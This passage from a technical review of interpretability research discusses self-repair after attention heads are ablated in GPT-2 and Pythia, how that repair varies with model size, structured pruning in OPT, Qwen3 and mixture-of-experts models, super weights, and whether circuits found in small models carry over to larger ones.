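| 3 name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score | – |
| 2 negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score | Lower it less |
| 8 backup name movers | Contribute little | Raise the score of "Mary" |

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model would have heads that lower the score of the right answer, based on what one of these negative heads does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. Likewise, it lowers the score of "Mary" because the model is about to repeat a word from the text. This copy suppression accounts for about 77%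 of the head's effect on ordinary text.

### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The model's lead for the right name fell by only 5%, because the eight backup heads took over. The researchers guessed that dropout was responsible, since switching off random units during training favors a model with spares.

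Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a baseball player plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the top answer's lost score. Part of the repair came from another attention layer that contributed more than usual, which they called the Hydra effect. The rest came from late neuron layers that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

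Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text. They compared the resulting change in the correct token's score with the head's direct contribution, the amount its own output adds to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

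For many heads in later layers, the model partly repaired the damage from removing the head, according to this measure, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A statement like "the model repairs 70% of the damage" is therefore an average over very different cases.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before a transformer scores the next token, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and affect the scores more. If the right token has a score of 15 and the stream shrinks by 2%, rescaling adds about 0.3 to the score, enough to offset the loss of a small contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling can make up for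 around 30% of a head's direct contribution.

They also tentatively suggest that the backups exist because many heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to do it signals to later heads that it is done. If that head is removed, a later head does it instead. On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even in the intact model, so "backup" may describe their place in the order of heads more than their purpose.

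### Why testing heads one at a time misses backups

Like the spare French detector in the toy text network, a backup name mover may respond only when the usual heads are missing. In the intact model, it would then look like a head with no role in the task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This identified the backups in GPT-2 small much better than removing heads one at a time.

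The real backups are already partly active in the intact model. On the paper's prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the lead for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the experimenters instead kept the backups from responding by holding them at their usual output, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose them.

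The method requires knowing which heads to remove first, and it works less well on other tasks. Across 12 tests of four kinds of mechanism, a head's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair it carried out.

Other evidence suggests that testing heads one at a time is unreliable in many models. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied small transformers trained to sort or reverse sequences and found that removing a group of heads together did 14 times the damage that individual removals predicted. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked heads by the effect of corrupting a head's output in a normal run, and again by the effect of restoring its normal output in a run where the sentence has unrelated names. The two rankings would agree if each head acted independently, but their correlation was 0.51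 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Results for single heads may therefore become even less reliable in larger models.

### Separating damage from repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with model size. They zeroed the outputs of retrieval heads, a broader group than the name movers, in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

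Their method is a form of bookkeeping. The model's lead for the right name is the sum of the direct contributions of all its components, plus a term for the final rescaling. Removing some heads can therefore change the lead in only four ways:

- The removed heads no longer make their contribution, *D*.
- The suppression heads subtract less than before, which gives back *R*.
- All the other heads and neuron layers change their contributions by a net amount *B*, the backup response.
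- The final rescaling changes the lead by *N*.

The total change in the lead is −*D* + *R* + *B* + *N*. The harm *H* is the amount by which the lead falls, so

> H = D − R − B − N

This holds by definition for any model. Any of the last three terms can be negative, which adds to the harm. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, removing the top ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this, the backup response 0.51, and rescaling the remaining 0.14.

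Removing ten heads from every model would not be a fair comparison, because the top ten contribute anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The middle two rows below follow from the percentages they report:

| Logits | 410M | 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed contribution, *D* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
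| Released suppression, *R* | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Backup response and rescaling, *B* + *N* | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Harm, *H* | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The 410M model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, so its lead grew a little. The 12B model repaired only about 0.12. It also had much less suppression to release, since the suppression heads in the intact models reduced the lead by only 0.2 logits (about 5%) at 12B, compared with 1.1 (about 25%) at 410M.

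The intact models were similarly confident, so their losses in logits can be compared directly. The two leads were 4.31 and 4.32 logits, so a loss of 0.5 is about 12% of either, and it is between 10% and 13% for the other four models. The 12B model's odds in favour of the right name fell from about 75 to 1 to about 51 to 1, which would rarely change its answer.

How the researchers arrived at 0.5 is a bigger concern. They removed retrieval heads one by one in the 410M and 1B models, but in the four larger models they tried removing one head, then ten, then twenty. The 12B figure was therefore interpolated between widely spaced measurements.

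### Repair at six sizes

A second experiment avoids that problem. Gupta and colleagues set the damage to about 0.8 logits in each model, partly turning down the last head where necessary, and tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. The table omits the effects of neuron layers and rescaling, none of which exceeded 0.12 logits. The head counts come from Pythia's published architecture.

| Model | Heads in the model | *D* | Released suppression | Response of other heads | Harm | Share repaired |
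|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 128 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 384 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 1,440 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 32% |

Repair dropped sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The three smaller models repaired everything, and the three larger ones repaired less than half. Between those two sizes, the number of heads also nearly triples and the number of layers rises from 24 to 32. Repair changed much less within the two pairs of models that have the same number of layers and heads (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B), even though the larger model in each pair has about three times as many parameters. The architecture might therefore matter more than the parameter count.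 Six models, each trained once, are too few to settle this, and the paper's error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

Suppression also matters less at other sizes than the comparison between 410M and 12B suggests. In the 1B and 1.4B models, the suppression heads contributed nothing to the repair, and other heads did almost all of it. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response.

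The number of backup heads grew with model size. Nine heads accounted for 90% of the positive response at 410M and 34 did at 12B, just over 2% of all heads in both cases. The number of retrieval heads also grew, from 98 to 389, while their share stayed close to a quarter. The larger model had about four times as many heads of each kind, but they restored less of the loss.

The backup heads still reduced the harm from removal. When Gupta and colleagues held them at their usual output in the 12B model, the harm rose by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07 logits. The researchers suggest that the responses of different heads partly cancel out but have not tested this.

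The opposing changes may come from heads that depended on the removed ones. Without their usual input, these heads may work less well, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Results from the 2.8B model give some support for this. With both backup and suppression heads held at their usual output, removing heads that contributed 0.89 logits caused a loss of 1.77 logits, so other components must have added to the loss. The larger models may therefore have more breakage, not just a weaker response to the removal.

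### Whether larger models need less correction

Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into scores as if that layer were the final one. In the four smaller models, the lead for the right name rose above its final value and then fell. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the end. They propose that small models overshoot and use suppression to correct the excess, while larger models need less correction. This would explain why the smallest model has so much suppression to release when heads are removed, and larger models have less.

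To test this, they examined four of the models at about ten points in training. Suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, as the hypothesis predicts. But this is only a correlation, and both might grow because the model is getting better at copying names. Testing whether one affects the other would require an experiment that changes one of them during training.

Other results complicate the hypothesis. The 1B and 1.4B models also overshot, yet they released almost no suppression after damage. The overshoot disappears when the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, so part of the late fall in the lead must come from the wrong name catching up, which suppression of the right name can't explain.

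Suppression heads may not do the same thing in every model. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the suppression head in GPT-2 medium seems to lower the score of the wrong name, "John", which helps the model answer correctly. Weakening such a head would add to the harm.

Large models still seem to use some forms of correction. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly reverse the output of the layer just before them in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The effect appeared at different model sizes and developed during pretraining. They measured a layer's whole output, not its effect on one name, and did not test Pythia, so their result doesn't contradict the hypothesis but does limit it to the correction of particular answers.

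The OPT family shows a similar trend in suppression. Across four models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of damage left after suppression release rose with size when the damage was 0.5 logits. In the largest model, suppression heads subtracted slightly more than before the damage. Even so, the smallest and largest models both repaired a substantial part of the damage as Gupta and colleagues removed more and more heads.

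### Damage from compression

Engineers rarely zero a chosen set of heads, but they often quantize models, which means storing the weights with less precision. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers, choosing how many heads to round so that the damage came as close as possible to 0.5 logits. The heads stayed active but contributed less. This is the share of the damage that reached the output:

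| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M and 12B | 55% | 91% |
| OPT, 125M and 6.7B | 41% | 98% |

The trend with model size runs in the same direction as in the ablation results, although the Pythia figures vary at intermediate sizes. But the 410M model repaired less than half of the damage from rounding, compared with all of the damage from ablation. Ablation therefore overstates how well a small model withstands this kind of compression. The rounding was often mild. In the 1.4B and 2.8B models, it never caused 0.5 logits of damage, even when the researchers rounded the weights of up to 40 and 170 heads, respectively.

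The researchers also pruned the models by zeroing half of all the heads. When they chose the heads at random, repair was near zero and showed no trend with model size. They then searched up to 200,000 random sets for ones that included most of the top ten retrieval heads, which the task depends on. With those sets removed, the models still repaired some of the damage, but larger models repaired less.

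The researchers left the suppression heads untouched in both experiments, which an ordinary compression method would not do. Damaging those heads too would directly raise the right name's score in some models and leave less suppression to release. Methods that remove large parts of a model could produce a different pattern.

Using zero as the replacement value may also affect the ablation results. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head changes the size of the residual stream more than other kinds of ablation do. Gupta and colleagues count the effect on the final rescaling separately, but later heads also receive unusual inputs, and larger models have more layers where this could cause problems. Repeating the comparison with mean or resample ablation would show how much of the difference between model sizes comes from using zero. The quantization results suggest that some of the difference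 would remain.

All of these measurements come from sentences with two names, built from 30 templates. Models may not repair other abilities at all. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, so a task that relies on those heads might be equally fragile in small and large models.

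## Pruning small and large language models

When Gupta and colleagues removed attention heads that they knew a task depended on, larger Pythia models compensated for less of the damage than smaller ones. Engineers who prune a model to make it cheaper to run instead look for the parts it can best do without. Larger language models usually seem able to lose a larger share of these parts before their scores fall.

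Structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons, layers or experts, while unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero, wherever they are. A neuron that has lost half of its input weights still exists and may do the same job as before, so unstructured pruning gives only indirect evidence about units. It also harms a network much less. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) note in *SparseGPT* that researchers can readily zero 90% of the weights in ResNet50, an image classifier. Removing more than half of its weights in whole columns usually lowers its accuracy, even with extensive retraining.

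### Early results on heads and weights

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed attention heads in an English-to-French translator and in BERT, an early Google language model. In the part of the translator that processes the English input, only 8 of 96 heads made a significant difference when removed alone, and half of those removals improved the translations. To remove many heads together, they ranked all the heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each one and removed the least important first. They could remove about 20% of the translator's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. Removing many heads could do more damage than the single removals suggest because the heads compensate for one another, or because many small losses add up.

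Most layers needed only one attention head if the rest of the network was intact. But cutting the last layer that connects the English to the French down to its best head reduced the translation score from 36 to about 22. In a smaller translation model, heads became redundant only during training. After one or two epochs, most heads mattered about equally, but from the tenth epoch onwards the model kept at least 85% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

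Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, ran a similar test on OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads. They ranked the heads separately for each of 14 language tasks. Average accuracy hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads. Removing feed-forward blocks, each of which contains all the neurons in a layer, did more harm. The model could lose about 20% of its 64 blocks with little effect on accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about 10% when it did. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the blocks together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on prompts without examples.

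That 70% can't be compared directly with BERT's 40%, because the models and tasks were different and Bansal and colleagues tested only one size of OPT. The 70% also depends on ranking the heads for the task being tested. When they used the ranking from a reading test to prune heads for two other tasks, accuracy held up until half of the heads were removed but had fallen sharply by the time 70% were gone.

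Frantar and Alistarh compared OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters by zeroing half of the weights in each layer. Magnitude pruning, the standard method, zeroes the smallest weights and leaves the others unchanged. Their own method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights so that each layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. Strengthening one French neuron in the toy text network made up for deleting the other in the same way. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the nine sizes.

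| Parameters | Intact | Half removed, rest adjusted | Change | Half removed, rest unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.7 | 36.9 | +33% | 193 |
| 1.3B | 14.6 | 17.5 | +19% | 17,000 |
| 6.7B | 10.9 | 11.6 | +6% | 969 |
| 13B | 10.1 | 11.2 | +10% | 12,000 |
| 30B | 9.6 | 9.8 | +2% | 168 |
| 175B | 8.4 | 8.2 | −2% | 43,000 |

Pruning did not worsen the perplexity of the largest models when the remaining weights were adjusted afterward. Without adjustment, perplexity rose sharply at every size, and the larger models generally did worse. The two methods also remove different weights, but adjustment explains most of the gap. A third method, which removes the smallest weights and then adjusts the rest, gave a perplexity of 32.5 at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 17,000 without adjustment.

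Bansal and colleagues suspected that large models of that period were undertrained, in which case some of OPT's redundancy came from too little training rather than from size. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports results consistent with this. OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B hardly changed until 50–60% pruning, while newer and smaller models such as LLaMA-3.2-3B began to decline sooner. But the older models were also the larger ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of size.

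### Four sizes of Qwen3

*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, using four dense models from the current Qwen3 family. To prune them, the researchers froze each model's weights and gave every head and neuron a multiplier that started at 1. They then trained the multipliers on 30 million tokens of educational web text, with a penalty that pushed the required share of them to zero. The table shows accuracy on nine tests of reading, common sense, science and mathematics, and separately on MathQA, the mathematics test.

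| Model | Average, intact | 20% of units removed | 50% removed | MathQA, intact | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 46.5 | 38.4 | 23.3 |
| 8B | 68.0 | 65.9 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 42.8 | 24.3 |
| 14B | 71.6 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 |
| 32B | 72.1 | 71.1 | 66.5 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The trend holds for average accuracy. Removing half of the units lowered the 4B model's average accuracy by nearly 18 points and the 32B model's by less than 6. When only 20% of the units were removed, the losses were much smaller, and the two largest models lost about the same amount.

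Other recent work mostly agrees. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports that high levels of structured pruning are harder to reach in the smaller Qwen3 models. *COMPACT* (2025), which tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, reports that pruning neurons works better in larger models. *GPTailor* (2025) reports that a 13B model also tolerated the removal of whole layers better than a 7B one. *COMPACT* cautions that the vocabulary takes up a larger share of a small model's parameters, so removing 20% of all parameters can affect small and large models quite differently. The Qwen3 results avoid this problem because they are given as percentages of heads and neurons.

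The exception comes from encoders, which turn an image or a text into a vector for tasks such as search. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) pruned neurons and attention heads in 27 encoders with up to 8 billion parameters. Larger vision models tolerated more pruning, but among text models, tolerance depended more on the model family than on size.

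I'd be wary of concluding that the larger Qwen3 models are full of idle units.

 

After losing half of its units, the 32B model scored below the intact 8B model and only a point above the intact 4B model, although it still had roughly twice as many units as either. The tests also poorly measure what the extra size adds, since the intact 14B and 32B models score within a point of each other, so damage to the 32B model's other abilities would hardly affect its scores. The small models may have less redundancy for reasons other than size. They were trained partly on the outputs of larger models, and if all four models saw similar amounts of text, the 4B model saw about eight times as much per parameter as the 32B model.

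### Losses that an average hides

Removing 20% of the units from the 32B model lowered its average test score by 1 point but its MathQA score by 6. Gains on other tests partly offset this loss, including 2.4 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 7.6 to 7.3.

MathQA questions have five options, so guessing scores 20%, and the 4B model scored barely above that after losing half of its units. It kept 12% of its original margin over guessing, while the 32B model kept 46% after the same proportion was removed. The larger model is still more tolerant of pruning on this skill, but far less tolerant than its average suggests.

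Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that compressed models with similar accuracy can get different questions right. For example, if pruning turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers have changed.

Pruning also removes some kinds of knowledge before others. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* reports that factual recall disappears more abruptly than fluency. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four models that operate household devices and then retrained them on the task. The pruned models lost specific details before the general intent of a request, so a model might still dim a light but pick the wrong lamp. The dense models had a narrow safe range of pruning, beyond which performance fell sharply, while the mixture-of-experts models tolerated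 much more pruning.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that GPT-2 XL and Pythia models didn't need for a chosen language test. Scores on that test held steady or improved, but the models reproduced far fewer passages memorized from their training text. That loss may be welcome, but it means the heads were redundant only for the test.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

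A large model can work without billions of its weights and still depend on a single one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, zeroed one weight in Llama-7B. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy by only a percentage point.

The weight connects one neuron in an early layer to one dimension of the residual stream. It produces an enormous value there, which stays in the stream through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model heavily favours common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top choice is "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous value by hand recovered only about two fifths of the lost accuracy,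 so the weight must also matter in other ways.

Yu and colleagues published the locations of such weights in several models. The locations also show how many neurons are involved:

| Model | Critical weights | Neurons they belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 2 |
| OLMo 7B | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 |

In Llama and OLMo, larger models have more critical weights, but these make up a smaller share of all weights. The trend is weak, since Llama 2 has one critical weight at both 7B and 13B. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare how much removing these weights harms models of different sizes.

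A large weight isn't necessarily critical. Yu and colleagues zeroed 7,000 weights, some larger than the critical one, with little effect. Models of equal size also differ in how much they depend on a single weight or channel. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a channel in LLaDA-8B, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right. The channel's activations are up to five times as large as the next largest. Removing it made the model repeat itself endlessly, while removing the strongest channel in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly.

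These results are compatible with the large Qwen3 models' tolerance of pruning because a good pruning method finds the critical parts and keeps them. If a model has three critical neurons, deleting half of its neurons at random leaves all three in place only one time in eight, whether the model has a million neurons or ten million. A method that first measures what each neuron does should keep them every time. Random ablation could therefore ruin a language model that would be almost unharmed if a pruning method chose the same share of neurons to remove, even though wide image classifiers withstood random ablation well.

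### Many small experts or a few large ones

Larger parts of a network, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, can also be redundant or poorly specialized. With only a few experts, each has to cover many subjects, and several may learn the same common knowledge. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, tried to avoid both problems by using many small experts, plus a shared one that processes every token.

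Dai and colleagues compared two models that predicted text equally well. One followed an earlier design, GShard, with 16 large experts, two of them active for each token. The other had 63 small experts, seven of them active for each token, plus a shared expert. For each token, they blocked a share of the experts the router ranked highest and let the next ones take over. Loss rose more in the model with small experts, so its experts were harder to replace.

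The comparison is reasonably fair in one respect, because blocking a sixteenth of the experts removes roughly half of those each model would have used, one of two in GShard and about four of the seven small ones. But the GShard model had 1.5 times as many expert parameters, so it may have had more capacity to spare. The shared expert may also have made the others less alike, whatever their size, by taking over their common knowledge. It was certainly important, since loss rose from 1.81 to 2.41 (perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2) when Dai and colleagues replaced it with one more ordinary expert.

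Later tests show that experts within a model differ greatly in importance. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pruning a very small number of experts does serious damage, especially to mathematical reasoning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues pruned neurons inside the experts of a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model, removing the most from experts that the router rarely chose. When they instead removed the same 20% from every expert, average accuracy was about 2 points lower.

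A rarely chosen expert could be surplus, or it could specialize in something that rarely appears in the text used for pruning. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, suggest that at least some of the removed neurons were specialized. Removing 40% of its expert neurons lowered its average score by 3.4 points but its MathQA score by nearly 20. Neither study compared many small experts with a few large ones, so neither tests the original claim about interchangeability.

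### Tolerance after adjustment and selection

How much of a model can be pruned depends partly on the method. Half of the weights in the large OPT models were redundant in the sense that adjusting the other weights could compensate for their removal, but the models collapsed when they were removed without this adjustment. The Qwen3 multipliers allow a milder adjustment, since some end up above 1 and strengthen the units that remain.

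Longer retraining makes it even harder to judge whether the original units were redundant. *Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained from scratch in the same shape as a structurally pruned network did at least as well as the pruned and retrained one. If a pruned network recovers after long retraining, the smaller shape is big enough for the task, but the removed units might still have been doing essential work that the remaining units then had to learn.

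The choice of which units to remove matters just as much. When Simoncini and colleagues pruned a DINOv3 vision model to save 40% of its computation, it scored 69% on ImageNet photographs with their ranking method and less than 30% with every other method they tested on it. A failed attempt at pruning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks dispensable units. Nor does a successful attempt prove that its typical unit is dispensable. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, GPT-2 XL kept its score on a word-prediction test when the experimenters removed heads chosen for that test, but its accuracy fell from 61% to 20% when they removed heads at random.

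## Looking for small models' circuits in larger ones

Most of what researchers know about circuits comes from small language models, which have fewer components to test. The 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. If large models perform a task the way small ones do, researchers can use a circuit found in a small model to guide their search in a large one. Otherwise, they have to start again with every model.

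### What could carry over

A finding about a circuit can hold in a larger model at one level and fail at another. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the levels would be:

| Level | What the larger model would share |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | It rules out the repeated name and copies the other one |
| Kind of component | It has name movers, backups and suppression heads |
| Position | Its name movers are in the last third of its layers |
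| Exact number | It has three name movers |

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds the point in training at which a component appears and its relations to other components as ways to match components across models. A head's exact position can't be used this way, because the heads in a layer have no natural order. The third head in layer 5 of one model need not match the third head in layer 5 of another, even if the models differ only in their random starting weights.

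We have some reason to expect small and large models to learn similar algorithms. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compares networks that differ in width. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss and made the same predictions on individual test examples. This lasted throughout training on a simple image task, but on ImageNet and language modelling the networks diverged. Averaging several narrow networks removed the differences caused by random starting weights, but the average still did worse than one wide network. Simple abilities that models learn early are therefore the best candidates for carrying over to larger models.

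### When and where a simple head appears

Trott tested one of the simplest kinds of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The experiment used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine sets of starting weights.

At every size, strong attention to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves showing its rise had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then climb at about the same time will correlate strongly. The position of the attention head responsible was much less consistent. In the 14M models, it tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the starting weights, and its relative depth matched only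 loosely across model sizes.

Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier, and it became stronger. Part of the difference in strength could come from having more heads. Each curve follows the model's strongest head, and the 410M model has 384 heads, compared with 48 in the 70M model. The highest of 384 values will usually exceed the highest of 48, even if the typical head is equally strong in both models. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what the models use them for.

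### Name completion in six Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks that even small models can do: completing names, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, giving a war an end year later than its start year, and matching a verb to its subject.

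They treated each model as a web of connections between attention heads and neuron layers. For each connection, they estimated how much performance would change if it carried the signal from an altered prompt, such as one in which the other name is the right answer. They ranked the connections by this estimate and looked for the smallest set of high-ranking ones that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They repeated the search at many points in training.

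They examined the algorithm itself only for name completion. At the end of training, the 160M model used three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that a name has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name movers copy the other name, while suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

Tigges and colleagues checked a step in another model by ablating the heads that should carry it out and dividing the damage by the damage from ablating everything that could affect that step. The scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. The 70M model never learned the task. At a score of 50%, other components could still contribute substantially, but the main route was recognizably the same across a 17-fold range in size.

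The heads that carried it out changed even within one model as it trained. One head in the 160M model began working as a name mover after 4 billion training tokens and stopped at 30 billion, but performance held steady because other heads took over. The larger models also used a kind of head that detects duplicate tokens, which the 160M circuit lacked.

Heads with the same label can have different effects. The suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia help the model by lowering the wrong name's score, unlike those in GPT-2 small and those that Gupta and colleagues found, also in Pythia.

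The number of components in a circuit tended to rise with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the years result is significant. The averages also include early points in training, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little. The share of a model's components that belong to the circuit could still fall as their number rises, since the 2.8B model has 21 times as many heads as the 70M model.

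### Which heads learn from examples

A language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads are responsible for most of this ability. The evidence for small models made only of attention layers came from ablations, but the evidence for large models with neuron layers was mainly correlational.

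*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two competing explanations of in-context learning, one based on induction heads and the other on function-vector heads. Function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding that vector to the model's activity can make the model perform the task without any examples.

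Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by measuring how strongly it attended to the right earlier token in a repeated random sequence. They scored it as a function-vector head by giving the model examples with shuffled answers, inserting the head's average output from correct examples, and measuring how much more likely the right answer became. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But heads that scored highly on one usually scored fairly highly on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

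They therefore ablated each kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In the 70M model, the two kinds mattered about equally for accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially. This gap widened with model size.

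Someone who had studied only the 70M model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in the larger ones. But that model is an unreliable baseline, because 2% of its 48 heads is only one head. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with earlier work to a difference in measurement, not model size. The earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models, although their advantage shrank as the models got larger.

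Small and large models both contain induction heads and function-vector heads, but they differ in how much they rely on each, which a catalogue of components would not show. Some function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but none changed in the other direction.

### An ability the smaller models lacked

Chinchilla presents a harder case, because the smaller models in its family could not do the task at all. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how it answers exam questions with four options labelled A to D. They scored the models in two ways, by the letter they chose and by the answer text they preferred:

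| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing on these multiple-choice questions gives 25% accuracy. The 7B model had learned some of the answers but could not convert them into letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the reason is that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not that the conversion is inherently difficult. A small model trained on more of them might develop a comparable circuit.

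Methods from small models worked well at first. The researchers calculated each component's direct contribution to the right letter's score and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 neuron layers) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Those 32 heads are 0.6% of the model's heads. When the researchers inserted the outputs of all 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

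"Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's label and raise its score. Earlier heads guide this attention by carrying information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Induction heads in small models would have suggested a different mechanism, in which the model attaches each letter to its answer text and then looks up the text to retrieve the letter.

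Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to determine what makes the correct letter heads attend to a particular token. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and attends where they match. In these heads, the researchers could compress the part of the queries and keys that distinguishes the four options to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that those dimensions represented "the *n*th item in a list" and tested the guess by changing the prompts.

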